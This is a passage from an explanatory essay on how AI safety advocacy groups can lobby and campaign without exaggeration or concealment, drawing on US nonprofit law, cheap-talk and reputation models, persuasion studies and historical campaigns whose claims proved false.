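# Building Effective AI Safety Political Organizations Without Sacrificing Honesty

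## What is a single-issue political organization, and in what ways can it mislead?

A single-issue political organization works to change public policy on one question and takes no position on most others. Such organizations and their supporters form a single-issue movement, whose members work together on that question even though they may disagree about other issues. The British campaign against the slave trade was such a movement, and so was AIDS activism in the 1980s and 1990s. A recent example is the movement for laws on advanced artificial intelligence. Many of its members fear extinction risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes the death of all humans. Their fear centers on superintelligence, meaning AI that is far more capable than humans at nearly all mental tasks. Others joined because they worry about children using chatbots or distrust large technology companies.

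Researchers in these organizations publish studies and draft model laws. Lobbyists meet legislators and their aides. Public campaigners buy advertisements, gather signatures and hold demonstrations, and election spenders pay to get friendly candidates into office or hostile ones out. Nearly all of this work requires people to shorten a complicated argument. *On exporting agency to Washington, DC*, a post by ethanelasky (2026) on the discussion forum LessWrong, advises AI researchers who visit a congressional office to bring a memo of between half a page and three pages. The post also notes that congressional aides sometimes write bill text themselves, and that many want to learn about AI but do not know whom to trust. Such an aide can check little of what a visitor tells them.

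### Legal forms in the United States

US law requires different legal forms for different kinds of political work, and a movement usually needs several of them. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) oversees tax-exempt groups, and the Federal Election Commission (FEC) enforces federal campaign finance law.

| Form | What it may do | What it discloses about donors |
|---|---|---|
| 501(c)(3) charity | Research and education, limited lobbying, no election work | Gives large donors' names to the IRS, which keeps them private (except for donors to private foundations) |
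| 501(c)(4) | Unlimited lobbying for its cause, and some election work | Generally names no donors, either to the IRS or to the public |
| PAC (political action committee) | Takes capped gifts and passes capped sums to candidates | Reports donors to the FEC |
| Super PAC | Raises and spends unlimited sums on elections, independently of candidates | Reports donors to the FEC |

Charities face the tightest limits, and in exchange their donors can deduct gifts from taxable income. Chung (2025) explains in *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* that lobbying may form "no substantial part" of a charity's activities. "Substantial" has no fixed meaning unless the charity opts for a numerical test, which lets it spend on lobbying, untaxed, 20 percent of its first $500,000 of expenditure, 15 percent of the next $500,000, 10 percent of the third $500,000 and 5 percent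 of the rest, up to $1 million a year. A charity that spends $2 million could spend $250,000 of it on lobbying, including no more than $62,500 on urging the general public to press legislators. As of a 2012 count, fewer than 2 percent of eligible charities had opted for this test. Nonpartisan research generally doesn't count as lobbying, so research institutes can easily operate as charities.

Lobbying groups tend to choose the 501(c)(4) form. The IRS allows such a group to make lobbying its main activity, but election work must stay secondary. Officials judge whether it is secondary by looking at money, staff time, volunteers and other facts of the case. In 2013 the IRS proposed clearer rules, then dropped them after a record number of public comments, and Congress has since barred the agency from spending money on new ones. Since 2020, according to Chung, a 501(c)(4) has had to tell the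 IRS the size of each large gift but not who gave it. The FEC requires the group to report its own spending on messages that call for a candidate's election or defeat if that spending exceeds $250 for one election in a calendar year.

An ordinary PAC can accept at most $5,000 a year from one person, according to the FEC's *Contribution limits to nonconnected PACs*, while a super PAC can accept any amount, including from corporations and unions. Super PACs date from 2010, when two court rulings, *Citizens United* and *SpeechNow*, removed limits on independent election spending and on contributions to committees that only do such spending. Super PACs may not give money to candidates or coordinate advertising with them. They must name their donors, but the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* notes that the public may not learn where the money originated. If a donor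 gives to a 501(c)(4) that then gives to a super PAC, the super PAC's filing may name only the 501(c)(4).

Enforcement has stalled. CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day* (2026) reported that in October 2026 the FEC had only two members and could not enforce the law. Political Wire's *Federal Campaign Watchdog Hobbled as 2028 Race Looms* (2026), relaying the New York Times, reported that the commission had lacked a quorum for 19 months and that hundreds of political figures faced complaints nobody was examining. Committees still file their reports, but a group that files a false or incomplete one currently has little to fear from the commission. These rules also cover only money, not arguments, so a 501(c)(4) can account for every dollar and still mislead the senators it lobbies.

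### Message discipline, coalition breadth and capture

Message discipline means having every spokesperson repeat a few chosen points and leave others out. Campaigners practice it because listeners remember little and a stray remark can dominate news coverage. One example is a letter to Senate leaders dated September 16, 2026, signed by twenty organizations and published by one of them, the lobbying group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The signatories asked for binding government safety standards, mandatory independent audits of AI models, and a federal law that leaves states free to go further. They gave one sentence to whistleblower protection and rules on children's chatbots.

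The same letter illustrates coalition breadth, which is how far the members of an alliance differ in party, motive and ultimate goal. The signatories include the consumer group Public Citizen, the Institute for Family Studies and Common Sense Media, which works on children and technology. Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has proposed an international treaty on advanced AI, signed as an individual. A broad alliance can reach offices that none of its members could reach alone, but it has trouble answering when a senator asks what its members would want next.

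An organization is captured when its positions shift towards the interests of a donor, a party, a company or its own staff. This can happen without anyone lying. A group that depends on one company's money may gradually stop raising subjects that embarrass that company, and its spokespeople may sincerely believe everything they still say. Outsiders therefore often notice capture before insiders do.

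### Four ways to mislead

Imagine a group called the Lantern Project, which wants a federal license for every large AI model. It could mislead people in any of these ways:

- By a false or exaggerated claim, one that the evidence does not support or supports only in a weaker form. Lantern tells a committee that most AI researchers expect human extinction within ten years, when the survey it relies on found that only a small minority do.
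- By a selective account, in which true statements add up to a false picture. Lantern commissions six polls on licensing and publishes only the two that found majority support.
- By a concealed goal, an aim that an organization holds but keeps from the people it asks for support. Lantern assures a senator that licensing is all it wants, while its staff plan to use the licensing office to end the training of large models.
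- By concealed sponsorship, which means hiding who pays for or started a campaign. A company that sells license audits pays Lantern's bills, and Lantern presents itself online as a network of worried parents.

Critics call concealed sponsorship astroturfing when the sponsor makes the campaign look like a grassroots movement, as in the Lantern case. These faults can overlap, and only the first requires anyone to make a false statement.

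Leaving things out is not deceptive in itself. Listeners know that speakers choose what to cover, and nobody expects a cancer charity to talk about heart disease. A group may lead with the harm that most concerns a particular legislator, or talk about audits all year because legislators are considering an audit bill. Emphasis becomes deceptive when it leaves out something the listener could reasonably expect to hear. Campaigners can check for this by asking whether the audience would feel misled on learning what was left out.

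The test is to imagine a real listener reading the omission, written as a plain sentence, in tomorrow's newspaper. If that person would think "I assumed as much," the speaker was choosing an emphasis, but if they would think "You should have told me," the speaker deceived them. Nobody would be troubled to learn that Lantern also favors whistleblower protection, while almost anyone who had relied on the other two polls would be troubled to learn that it had buried four unfavorable ones.

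The test allows ordinary bargaining. A legislator expects lobbyists to keep quiet about the least they would accept, and would not feel cheated to learn that they had a fallback position. Hiding the most they want is different, because the legislator may be helping to build something that the lobbyists mean to use for another purpose. The September letter does fairly well on this test. Its signatories called their requests the "minimum threshold" and wrote of "plausibly existential" risks, so a senator who later heard about MIRI's treaty would have had fair notice that some of them might want more. If they had promised that three measures would be enough, the senator would have reason to complain.

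It can be hard to judge whether an omission is misleading when audiences are mixed, because one that doesn't bother one senator may infuriate another, or the group's own donors. A sensible rule is to consider the listener who has the most at stake in the missing fact. A supporter may also be disappointed by a group's position on some other issue without having been misled, if they had no right to hear about it. Not mentioning a distant goal may be innocent, but giving an evasive answer when someone asks about it is not.

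AI safety groups have a particular reason to care how their omissions look. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, Richard Ngo (2024), then a researcher at OpenAI, argued that these groups seek power to an unusual degree: they raise large sums, pursue influence inside governments and companies, and prefer to hire people who share their concerns. He did not accuse them of bad motives. But outsiders cannot easily tell a sincere group from a self-interested one when both would take the same steps, so they respond to the gain in power and discount the stated reasons. This is one insider's observation, not a measurement. If it is right, an audience will assume the worst about a hidden aim or donor, even when the group had an innocent reason for silence.

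### AI safety groups and their opponents in December 2026

The groups differ widely in what they ask for. According to ethanelasky, most of the AI bills before Congress are modest compared with a pause, and only one, a ban on superintelligence from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, goes much further.

| Kind | Examples | What they ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Research bodies | MIRI | An international treaty on advanced AI |
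| | FAR.AI | Binding federal standards and independent audits |
| Lobbying groups | Americans for Responsible Innovation, Encode AI, Secure AI Project | The same, with no weakening of state laws |
| | ControlAI | Recognition of extinction risk by lawmakers, and binding rules |
| Protest and grassroots groups | PauseAI | A temporary pause in training the most powerful general systems |
| | Stop AI | No artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across the board |
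| | Humans in Control | A verifiable international agreement not to build AI that people cannot control |
| Election funders | Public First Action and its super PACs | Binding rules for leading developers, with support from both parties |
| | Guardrails Alliance, Tomorrow Together | Candidates who stand up to the AI industry |

The protest groups are easy to confuse. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, from November 2025, traces Stop AI to a dispute inside PauseAI, whose leaders would not allow illegal direct action. Stop AI's members have since blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices. PauseAI organizes volunteers in more than 15 countries, and in 2026 it reported having raised only about $600,000 since 2023. Its supporters object to the label "anti-AI" because many of them like the technology and oppose only AGI. Humans in Control, founded in January 2026, wants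 to make AI safeguards an issue in the 2028 election.

AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million on the midterm elections by November 6, 2026, including $44.4 million on the side of regulation, according to Gage (2026) in *The AI factions*. Gage distinguishes funders who fear a catastrophe from populists who object to who controls AI, a difference that the usual label "pro-safety" hides. Some of the populists threaten politicians as well as trying to persuade them. In October, Gold (2026) reported in *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* that Guardrails Action had promised "active, mobilized opposition" to politicians who would not commit to safety regulation.

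The other $27.9 million came from the industry's side, mostly from Leading the Future. This super PAC network started in August 2025 with $100 million and backing from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its founders told Fortune (2025) that they would oppose policies that "stifle innovation, enable China to gain global AI superiority" or delay AI's benefits.

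They argue that useful products arrive later when developers must first satisfy regulators, which hurts the patients and workers who would have gained from them. Compliance also favors incumbents, because a giant company can spread the cost of lawyers and audits over billions in revenue and a startup cannot. American rules do not bind Chinese developers, so strict ones could hand the lead to a rival government. In their view, state laws make these problems worse. The R Street Institute complains in *Winning the AI Future* that just four states had introduced a quarter of all pending AI laws and could end up setting policy for the whole country. The Senate Commerce Committee's 2025 *Investing in AI and Beating China in the AI Race* also links a patchwork of state rules to the loss of American dominance.

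R Street still wants Congress to pass a baseline AI statute and a privacy bill. The argument about incumbents is weaker against rules that exempt small developers. The argument about China is stronger against a purely national law than against a treaty, if China would sign one and other countries could verify compliance.

Some opponents go further and accuse the movement of dishonesty. In November 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, said that a few billionaires had manufactured public distrust of AI with $1 billion in "propaganda money". Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, traces the figure to the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who found that a small circle of donors provided much of the funding for hundreds of groups. Sacks also cited a poll in which 83 percent of Chinese respondents, but 39 percent of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed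 its harms. The poll does not show what caused that gap. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about the donors' movement, replied that most people worry about job loss, bias and cheating, which are not the dangers the billionaires talk about. Weiss-Blatt's evidence does establish that the money is concentrated, but a charge of concealed sponsorship would also need evidence that the groups hid it. At least one recipient, Transformer, tells its readers that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field.

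## Does exaggeration pay with lawmakers and with the public?

In October 1989 the magazine *Discover* published an interview with Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist who wanted the public to take global warming seriously. Schneider said that scientists owe people the whole truth, including every doubt and caveat, but that they are also human beings who want to prevent a disaster, and for that they need public support and a lot of press coverage. "So we have to offer up scary scenarios, make simplified, dramatic statements," he said, and say little about any doubts. He called this a "double ethical bind" that no formula could solve, and said that each scientist had to decide how to balance effectiveness and honesty. He then added, "I hope that means being both," a sentence critics usually leave out when they quote him.

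The shortened version circulated for decades. In March 1996 the economist Julian Simon, writing in the newsletter of the American Physical Society, credited Schneider with the words "Scientists should consider stretching the truth", which he had never said. Simon told the editor about the error after the issue had gone to print. Schneider replied that even the accurate fragment misled readers without its last line. He wrote that he had been criticizing sound bites because they leave too little time to cover the caveats or present all the plausible threats. He was still correcting people in 2009, when he called the quotation "a major misquote" in an email that appears in ClimateSight's *The Schneider Quote* (2009).

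Schneider also complained that critics left out his remedies. He recommended using metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, and writing at several lengths, from editorials to books, so that anyone who read the short version could look up the long one. He urged scientists to say which of their probabilities rested on data and which on judgment, and to tell audiences that deciding what to do about a risk is a value judgment.

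These are good habits, but they don't settle what to do when the accurate version fails to get attention. Curry (2011), a climate scientist and blogger, argued that the bind arises only when scientists try to influence policy. Campaigners can't avoid it by staying out of policy, because influencing policy is their job, so it matters a great deal to them whether exaggeration works.

### Cheap talk

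Lawmakers know that their visitors want something, and they discount what they hear. Economists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker gives up nothing by making it and the listener cannot verify it. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, built the standard model. A sender who knows the facts sends a message to a receiver, who then makes a decision that affects them both. In equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing only its own behavior, a sender whose preferences differ from the receiver's reveals only a range in which the truth lies. The receiver can learn more when their preferences are closer.

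Suppose, for example, that a congressional aide wants an AI bill to be exactly as strict as the danger warrants, on a scale from 0 to 1, and starts out thinking every level of danger is equally likely. A campaigner knows the true level but wants the bill to be 0.1 stricter than that. If the aide believed exact figures, the campaigner would report 0.5 when the truth was 0.4. The aide would learn to subtract 0.1, the campaigner would add more to compensate, and soon the aide could learn nothing from exact figures.

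The campaigner can still credibly send two rough messages: "low danger" when the true level is below 0.3, and "high danger" when it is above. The aide assumes the midpoint of the range each message covers, which is 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". If the danger is exactly 0.3, the campaigner wants a strictness of 0.4, which is halfway between 0.15 and 0.65, and so has no reason to prefer either message. Below 0.3 the campaigner does better by honestly saying "low", and above 0.3 by honestly saying "high". The cutoff equals 0.5 minus twice the gap between the strictness each side wants. When the gap reaches 0.25, the cutoff falls to zero and the aide can learn nothing from the campaigner.

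Exaggeration fools nobody in this model because the aide corrects for it, and the campaigner can no longer send a precise warning when one is needed. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture slides *Cheap Talk* cover the extreme cases. People with identical interests can tell each other everything, while talk is useless when one side's gain is always the other's loss.

Real offices differ from the model in two ways. The aide in the example knows exactly how much stricter a bill the campaigner wants, but a real group may conceal its goal. It then appears to want less than it does, so the aide discounts its claims too little. Real aides can also check some claims. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats cheap talk as one end of a range. At the other end, people can withhold information but cannot lie, because the listener can verify what they say. A lobbyist's visit usually mixes the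 two. An aide can read the bill or ask for the questions behind a poll, but cannot verify a claim that AI has a 30 percent chance of killing everyone.

### Lobbying as help for allies

Lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them, which means much of their work is not persuasion. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) proposed that lobbyists mainly give these allies free help. A legislator cares about many issues and has a small staff. A lobbyist knows one issue very well and can supply research, draft text and news of what other offices are planning. The legislator can then do more on that issue with the same staff.

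Hall and Deardorff compare this help to a matching grant, because the legislator must contribute some effort to use it. Suppose a lobbyist suggests a good amendment. The legislator tells an assistant to drop other work and develop it with the lobbyist, so the office does more on that issue and less on lower priorities. Few think tanks and public interest groups have a PAC, but according to the theory they still get meetings because they bring work the office can use.

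An allied legislator needs no convincing, so exaggeration gains little, and it can do real damage. The legislator may repeat a group's figure in a hearing or floor speech and be embarrassed if an opponent shows that it is false. The legislator's office then has good reason to get its research elsewhere.

This argument has a gap, because an ally who shares the group's goal may not mind a stretched claim if it works on colleagues. Hall and Deardorff cite an older study of lobbyists by Lester Milbrath, who observed that "most members of Congress hear what they want to hear." Allies want claims that will survive an attack, but some false claims do, especially on a technical subject that few people in the room understand. Advanced AI is also newer than most of the issues this research covers. More legislators are undecided about it, so AI safety groups probably do more persuading than the theory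 predicts.

Accounts of credibility in Washington mostly support the theory. One senator told the political scientist Donald Matthews, whose book appeared in 1960, that lobbyists could explain in half an hour what would take hours to learn by reading. Jeffrey Berry reported in 1999 that citizen groups saw research as their advantage over other lobbies, mainly because they had a reputation for accuracy. Their reports were also more likely to get favorable press coverage than those of companies and trade associations. Hall and Deardorff write that attempts to deceive legislators are uncommon and that "lying can ruin a lobbyist on Capitol Hill." Lobbyists known for milder evasions can also lose access.

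This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Lobbyists have a reason to tell researchers that honesty is essential to their work, and those who mislead people successfully are unlikely to mention it. Nobody in these accounts measured how often lobbyists lied or tracked what happened to those who did. But legislators' offices and citizen groups both say they value accuracy in a lobbyist, and they have different reasons for saying so.

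### When is a lie worth the risk?

The belief that lying ruins lobbyists depends on the assumption that they deal with the same lawmakers repeatedly. A lobbyist who will need the same office next year risks losing its trust by lying. A simple model shows how much this risk can deter lying.

Suppose a group's access to an office is worth V in each period, say a year. The group is considering one lie, which would bring an immediate gain of G. With probability p the office discovers the lie before the next year begins and never meets the group again. The group gives next year a weight of δ, a number between 0 and 1, compared with this year. Access next year is therefore worth δV today, access the year after is worth δ²V, and so on. The whole future relationship is worth:

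δV + δ²V + δ³V + … = δV/(1−δ)

A group that lies gains G for certain and loses that future with probability p. It does at least as well by staying honest when:

G ≤ pδV/(1−δ)

If we measure value in years of access, V is 1. With p at 0.5 and δ at 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.5 × 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or 4.5, so only a lie worth more than four and a half years of access would tempt the group. With δ at 0.5, the right-hand side falls to 0.5, and a lie worth more than six months of access would tempt it.

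The weight δ depends on both a group's impatience and how likely the relationship is to matter next year. A group that values next year's access at 95 percent of this year's, and sees a 5 percent chance that the whole question will be settled before then, has a δ of about 0.9. If it puts that chance at 47 percent, its δ is about 0.5.

The result is uncomfortable for AI safety groups because some of their members expect superintelligence within a few years and think little they do afterwards will matter. If they are sincere, they have weaker reputational reasons to be honest than a dairy lobbyist who expects to be visiting the same offices in twenty years. They may also think that one bill could prevent a catastrophe, which makes G enormous. A legislator who understands this could reasonably trust them less because they believe what they say. They may still be honest for other reasons, but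 they cannot reassure the legislator simply by pointing to their concern for their future reputation.

But in the model, access is worth the same every year, and someone who expects a crisis soon should value access just before it far more than usual. If V is 10 instead of 1, the bound at δ = 0.5 rises from 0.5 to 5, slightly higher than in the patient case. A group that expects to need senators' trust in an emergency two years from now has a strong reason not to lose it by exaggerating a poll result today. That reason no longer holds if the group thinks the current bill is the last chance.

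Billet, one of the researchers behind a survey of beliefs about the end of the world, says in UCI School of Social Ecology's *Apocalypse Now* that believing the end was near predicted more support for extreme action against current threats. Earlier work had suggested that people who expect the world to end care less about the future. The survey was preregistered and covered 1,409 people, following six smaller pilot studies, according to DW, the German broadcaster. The finding is a correlation, and extreme action need not involve dishonesty. Still, it suggests that among people with short horizons the greater danger comes from a large G, because they care so much about the outcome.

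The chance of detection, p, varies a great deal between claims. If p is 0.1 instead of 0.5, the bound at δ = 0.9 falls from 4.5 to 0.9. An aide can find a misquoted bill in an afternoon, but nobody can refute a forecast for 2040 until that year. Reputation therefore protects lawmakers best against lies about things they could have checked themselves. It also gives them some protection against concealed goals. Hall and Deardorff note that a group's goals are usually clear from its past testimony, press releases and website, and many people in AI safety have written about their aims on public forums for years.

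The model also leaves out several things that would change the answer:

- Forgiveness. Offices may take a group back. If exclusion lasts only two years, the bound at δ = 0.9 and p = 0.5 falls from 4.5 to about 0.86.
- Other groups' reputations. Suppose an exposed lie also costs four allied groups half their access. At δ = 0.5 the movement as a whole then expects to lose 1.5, while the group that lied expects to lose only 0.5. A lie worth 1 would pay for the group and hurt the movement.
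- Conscience. Most people dislike lying even when they would get away with it, and some staff would resign over it.
- Honest mistakes. An office may punish these too, since from outside they can look the same as lies.
- Opponents. A well-funded industry can pay people to search for errors, which raises p.

The second of these seems the most important for a small movement. A senator who has met four AI safety groups may not remember which one gave the inaccurate figure, and may trust all of them less. The groups therefore have a reason to police each other, but one that expects to close soon has the least reason to listen.

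### Stating uncertainty to the public

If exaggeration works anywhere, it might work on people who see a group's video once and scroll on, because the group has no continuing access to them to lose. In *Can acknowledging uncertainty make scientists more persuasive?*, the social psychologist Lauren Howe describes why many people expect it to work. Psychologists have found a "confidence heuristic", which means that in many situations people are more persuasive when they sound certain. A campaigner who admits doubt might therefore be less persuasive than one who doesn't.

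van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this in five experiments with 5,780 participants. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or the rise in global temperature. Some read only a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also read a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third group read a sentence saying that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. They then rated how far they trusted the number and the people who had written the report. Later experiments varied the wording and the size of the uncertainty, and one of them used migration, a subject on which the British public is divided.

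The researchers pooled the four online experiments. The table gives the change in trust, in standard deviations, compared with stating no uncertainty. Psychologists usually call 0.2 a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| How the text stated uncertainty | Change in trust in the number | Change in trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| As a numerical range | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| As an explicit sentence | −0.55 | −0.21 |
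| Both formats pooled | −0.34 | −0.12 |

People who read a range trusted the source about as much as people who read a bare figure. A vague sentence about the uncertainty lowered trust more, probably because readers couldn't tell from it how wrong the number might be. Participants' views on immigration affected how much they trusted the migration figures, but not how they reacted to the uncertainty.

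In the fifth experiment, on the BBC News website in October 2019, readers of a real article saw an unemployment rate of 3.9 percent, "an estimated 3.9%", or the estimate with a range from 3.7 to 4.1 percent. The 1,531 who answered a survey noticed the uncertainty when they saw the range, but their trust in the figure and in the statisticians did not change significantly. In the Nuffield Foundation's *Uncertainty about facts can be reported without damaging public trust in news*, van der Bles warned that presenting uncertain estimates as absolute could cause resentment "if people end up feeling misled."

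All of these texts concerned the past or present, where a statistician can calculate a range, but campaigners on AI mostly talk about the future. A closer comparison is a study of sea level predictions by Howe and colleagues (2019), described in De Witte (2019), *Stanford research shows how uncertainty in scientific predictions can help and harm*. The researchers gave a nationally representative sample of 1,174 American adults a prediction that the oceans would rise about 4 feet in the next century. Some people saw only that figure, some also saw a worst case of 7 feet, and some saw both the worst case and a best case of 1 foot. Half of all participants, drawn from all three groups, then read that storm surges could make the impact worse in unpredictable ways.

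Adding both the best and the worst case raised the share of people with high trust in the scientists by 7.9 percentage points over the single figure. The worst case alone did not have this effect, which matters for campaigners because quoting only the worst case is a common way to exaggerate. But the sentence about storm surges reversed the gain, lowering the share to 4.9 points below the level for the single figure. The results were similar across education levels and political parties.

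The sentence about storm surges was true, but it reduced trust. Extinction risk is more like the storm surge than the sea level, because nobody has a well-tested method for putting limits on it. A campaigner could say that experts' estimates run from under 1 percent to over 50 percent, which would at least sound bounded. But that range shows how much the experts disagree, and the true risk could lie outside it. Presenting it as a scientific margin of error would be a subtler exaggeration.

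### Answering objections

Campaigners also have to decide whether to mention the other side's arguments. A 1999 meta-analysis by the communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe statistically combined earlier experiments on this question. His *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002) describes the results, along with several related reviews. Each experiment compared two versions of a message. A positive correlation in the table means the more candid version persuaded more people.

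| Practice | Studies | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Raising objections and refuting them, instead of ignoring them | 42 | .08 |
| Raising objections without refuting them, instead of ignoring them | 65 | −.05 |
| Stating the conclusion openly | 17 | about .10 |
| Making the recommendation more specific | 18 | about .10 |
| Naming the sources of information | 13 | .07 |
| Spelling out the supporting argument | 18 | .14 |

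These effects are small. If half of all listeners were persuadable, a correlation of .08 would mean that one version persuaded about 54 percent and the other 46 percent. The effects are also unreliable in any single case. Across 1,149 studies of 30 choices of wording and format, the range of results to expect from a new study included both gains and losses for 28 of the choices. A campaigner who refutes objections will therefore sometimes persuade fewer people by doing so.

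Still, five of these six habits help a little on average. The exception is mentioning objections without refuting them, because a good objection left unanswered gives the audience a reason to disagree. The 1999 analysis also found that, on subjects other than consumer advertising, refuting objections made speakers more credible, while merely mentioning them made no significant difference.

Some objections can't be refuted. If a licensing law would slow some medical research, for example, an honest advocate can say only that the benefits are worth it, and the experiments do not show whether such a reply helps or hurts. O'Keefe also points out that people who think carefully about a message become more sensitive to the quality of its arguments, so a campaigner with weak arguments has reason to prefer a distracted audience. Committee staff read more closely than people scrolling through their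 phones, so the same exaggeration may work on the public and fail with staff.

### Frightening messages

The best-known argument that alarming people can backfire is *Apocalypse Soon?*, a 2011 paper by Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer at Berkeley. It argues that dire warnings about climate change threaten people's belief that the world is just and orderly, and that some people protect this belief by doubting the warnings.

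In the first of their two experiments, students read a news article about global warming that ended with either apocalyptic consequences or possible solutions. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Global Warming Warnings Can Backfire*, those who read the apocalyptic ending became more skeptical about global warming, while the others became more open to the evidence. Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism* describes the second experiment, which had 45 participants in 15 American cities. They unscrambled sentences suggesting either that justice always prevails or that it often doesn't, and watched a video of children in danger from climate change. Those given the sentences about justice always prevailing were more skeptical afterwards and less willing to reduce their own emissions.

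This is weak evidence for a general rule. The two articles in the first experiment differed both in how frightening they were and in whether they offered solutions, so either fear or hopelessness could explain the result. The second experiment tested the proposed mechanism in a very small sample. Everyone watched the same video, and only the sentences in the priming task varied. Many psychological findings from similar tasks have failed to replicate. Feinberg and Willer stressed that fear is most likely to backfire without a clear solution, and an AI group that describes a catastrophe and then asks for a specific law is at least offering one.

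### Messages about AI

Critics of extinction warnings have long argued that they distract the public from present harms such as bias and job losses. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested that claim in three online experiments in the United States and Britain. The experiments had 10,800 participants, according to *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong commentary. The researchers varied how they described AI's risks, then measured what people worried about. Even after apocalyptic warnings, participants stayed concerned about present harms, and they consistently ranked those above extinction. Gilardi said in a University of Zurich statement that the debate shouldn't force a choice between the two concerns.

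The title of the LessWrong commentary goes a little further than the evidence by calling the two worries complements, which would mean that raising one also raises the other. Hoes and Gilardi showed that extinction warnings do not reduce concern about present harms. That answers the critics, but it does not show that the warnings help anyone campaigning against bias. Their study also did not test whether the warnings make people vote, donate or call a senator.

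Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 respondents for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, a study of mobilization. They argue that warnings of extinction have failed to produce sustained public action because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and see no connection to their own lives. They also argue that concern rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health, and report that their tests support this. They work for campaigning and policy organizations, including the Seismic Foundation, and their paper recommends a strategy as well as reporting an experiment. But their result fits Hoes and Gilardi's finding that people care more about present harms.

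If it is right, an AI safety group that fears extinction would win more support by talking about something it considers less important. Such a group would be tempted to understate its main concern, and could do so without making a single false statement. Schneider worried about the opposite problem, scientists who made the danger sound worse than they believed it was.

### What a survey experiment can measure

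The results conflict in places. Feinberg and Willer found that frightening messages made people more skeptical, while Hoes and Gilardi found that people kept their other worries after reading about the end of humanity. Both may be true, since the first study measured belief in the danger and the second measured whether worry about one danger displaced worry about others. The findings on uncertainty conflict more directly. Howe and colleagues found that giving a range increased trust, and van der Bles and colleagues found that it made almost no difference. The reason may be that people expect a range on a forecast but are mildly surprised to find one on an unemployment figure. The most consistent pattern is that people accept doubt when a speaker tells them how large it is, and react badly when the speaker doesn't.

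None of these experiments tested exaggeration itself. The researchers compared true statements with other true statements, or a cautious version with a blunter one. This is partly for ethical reasons, since a researcher who tells a thousand people something false has to correct it before they leave. The evidence therefore shows that several kinds of candor have little downside, but not how much a successful exaggeration would have gained. An unchecked claim in a viral video could gain a lot.

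The harm from exaggeration is even harder to measure. A typical participant reads one message from an unfamiliar source and answers questions a few minutes later. No rival group replies, no journalist discovers the next year that a figure in the message was wrong, and the participant has no friend who stopped donating over it. Such an experiment can record the immediate benefit of sounding certain, but it ends before most of the possible damage could begin, so it will tend to make exaggeration look better than it is.

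In a longer study, researchers could recruit several thousand people, show half of them an overstated claim that a real group had already published, and show everyone the correction six months later. They could then ask how much each person trusted that group, other groups in the same movement and the underlying science, and ask again a year later. This would be expensive, and many participants would drop out or forget the claim. It would also miss damage that spreads through institutions, such as when an editor stops calling a group for comment or a committee stops inviting it to testify. The few dozen people involved in those decisions have long memories, but the study would miss them because they do not answer online surveys.

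## What happened to movements whose claims turned out to be false?

Survey experiments last only minutes, but reporters, scientists and economists have followed some false claims for years. In the five cases below, campaigners pressing for a policy change told the public something that was wrong or that the evidence did not support. There is no clear evidence that any of them knew their main claim was false, so the cases show what happens when people discover a falsehood, whether or not it began as a lie.

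### Alcohol lessons in American schools

Mary Hunt, a former chemistry teacher from Massachusetts, ran the schools campaign of the Woman's Christian Temperance Union (WCTU), a mass movement of women against alcohol. She wanted every American child to learn that alcohol is a poison in any amount. Textbooks written to her standards taught this as settled science, and some told children that liquor burned the skin off the throat.

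The union's members lobbied state legislators for compulsory lessons, then checked what their local schools taught. Publishers revised their textbooks to win Hunt's endorsement. In 1882, Vermont became the first state to require the lessons. Congress required them in the territories and the District of Columbia in 1886, and by 1901 every state had passed a similar law.

The Committee of Fifty, a group of scholars and other prominent men who had begun studying the liquor problem in 1893, challenged the lessons. *Physiological aspects of the liquor problem* (Atwater, Billings and colleagues, 1903) presented the findings of the committee's scientists. Atwater's experiments had shown that the body burns small amounts of alcohol for energy, much as it burns sugar. This contradicted the textbooks, though it did not make drinking wise. The committee called the lessons "neither scientific, nor temperate,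 nor instructive."

Hunt and her allies published a rebuttal and circulated it widely. It "defused" the committee's efforts, according to *1893*, an online history from the Frances Willard House, the museum in the home of the union's best-known president. The museum is not a hostile source, but it also accepts that critics had good reason to question some of Hunt's facts. After Hunt died in 1906, irregularities in her finances and conflicts of interest came to light and embarrassed the union. But her journal for teachers continued, the laws stayed in force, and many of the children who had taken the lessons were adults by the time the states ratified national Prohibition in 1919.

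### Missing children

In the early 1980s, after the abduction and murder of six-year-old Adam Walsh in Florida, campaign groups warned that as many as 1.5 million American children disappeared every year. The groups said that strangers kidnapped up to 50,000 of them and that as many as 4,000 were murdered after being abducted.

Dairies printed the faces of missing children on milk cartons. The Quad-City Times (1985) reported that by March 1985 the faces had spread to grocery bags, truck posters, soda bottles and a rock video, and New Jersey officials were discussing adding flyers to state employees' paychecks. A business could join in cheaply without offending anyone, and it had little reason to ask where the numbers came from. Congress had already passed a 1982 law that gave parents better access to the FBI's national database and a 1984 law that funded a national center for missing children.

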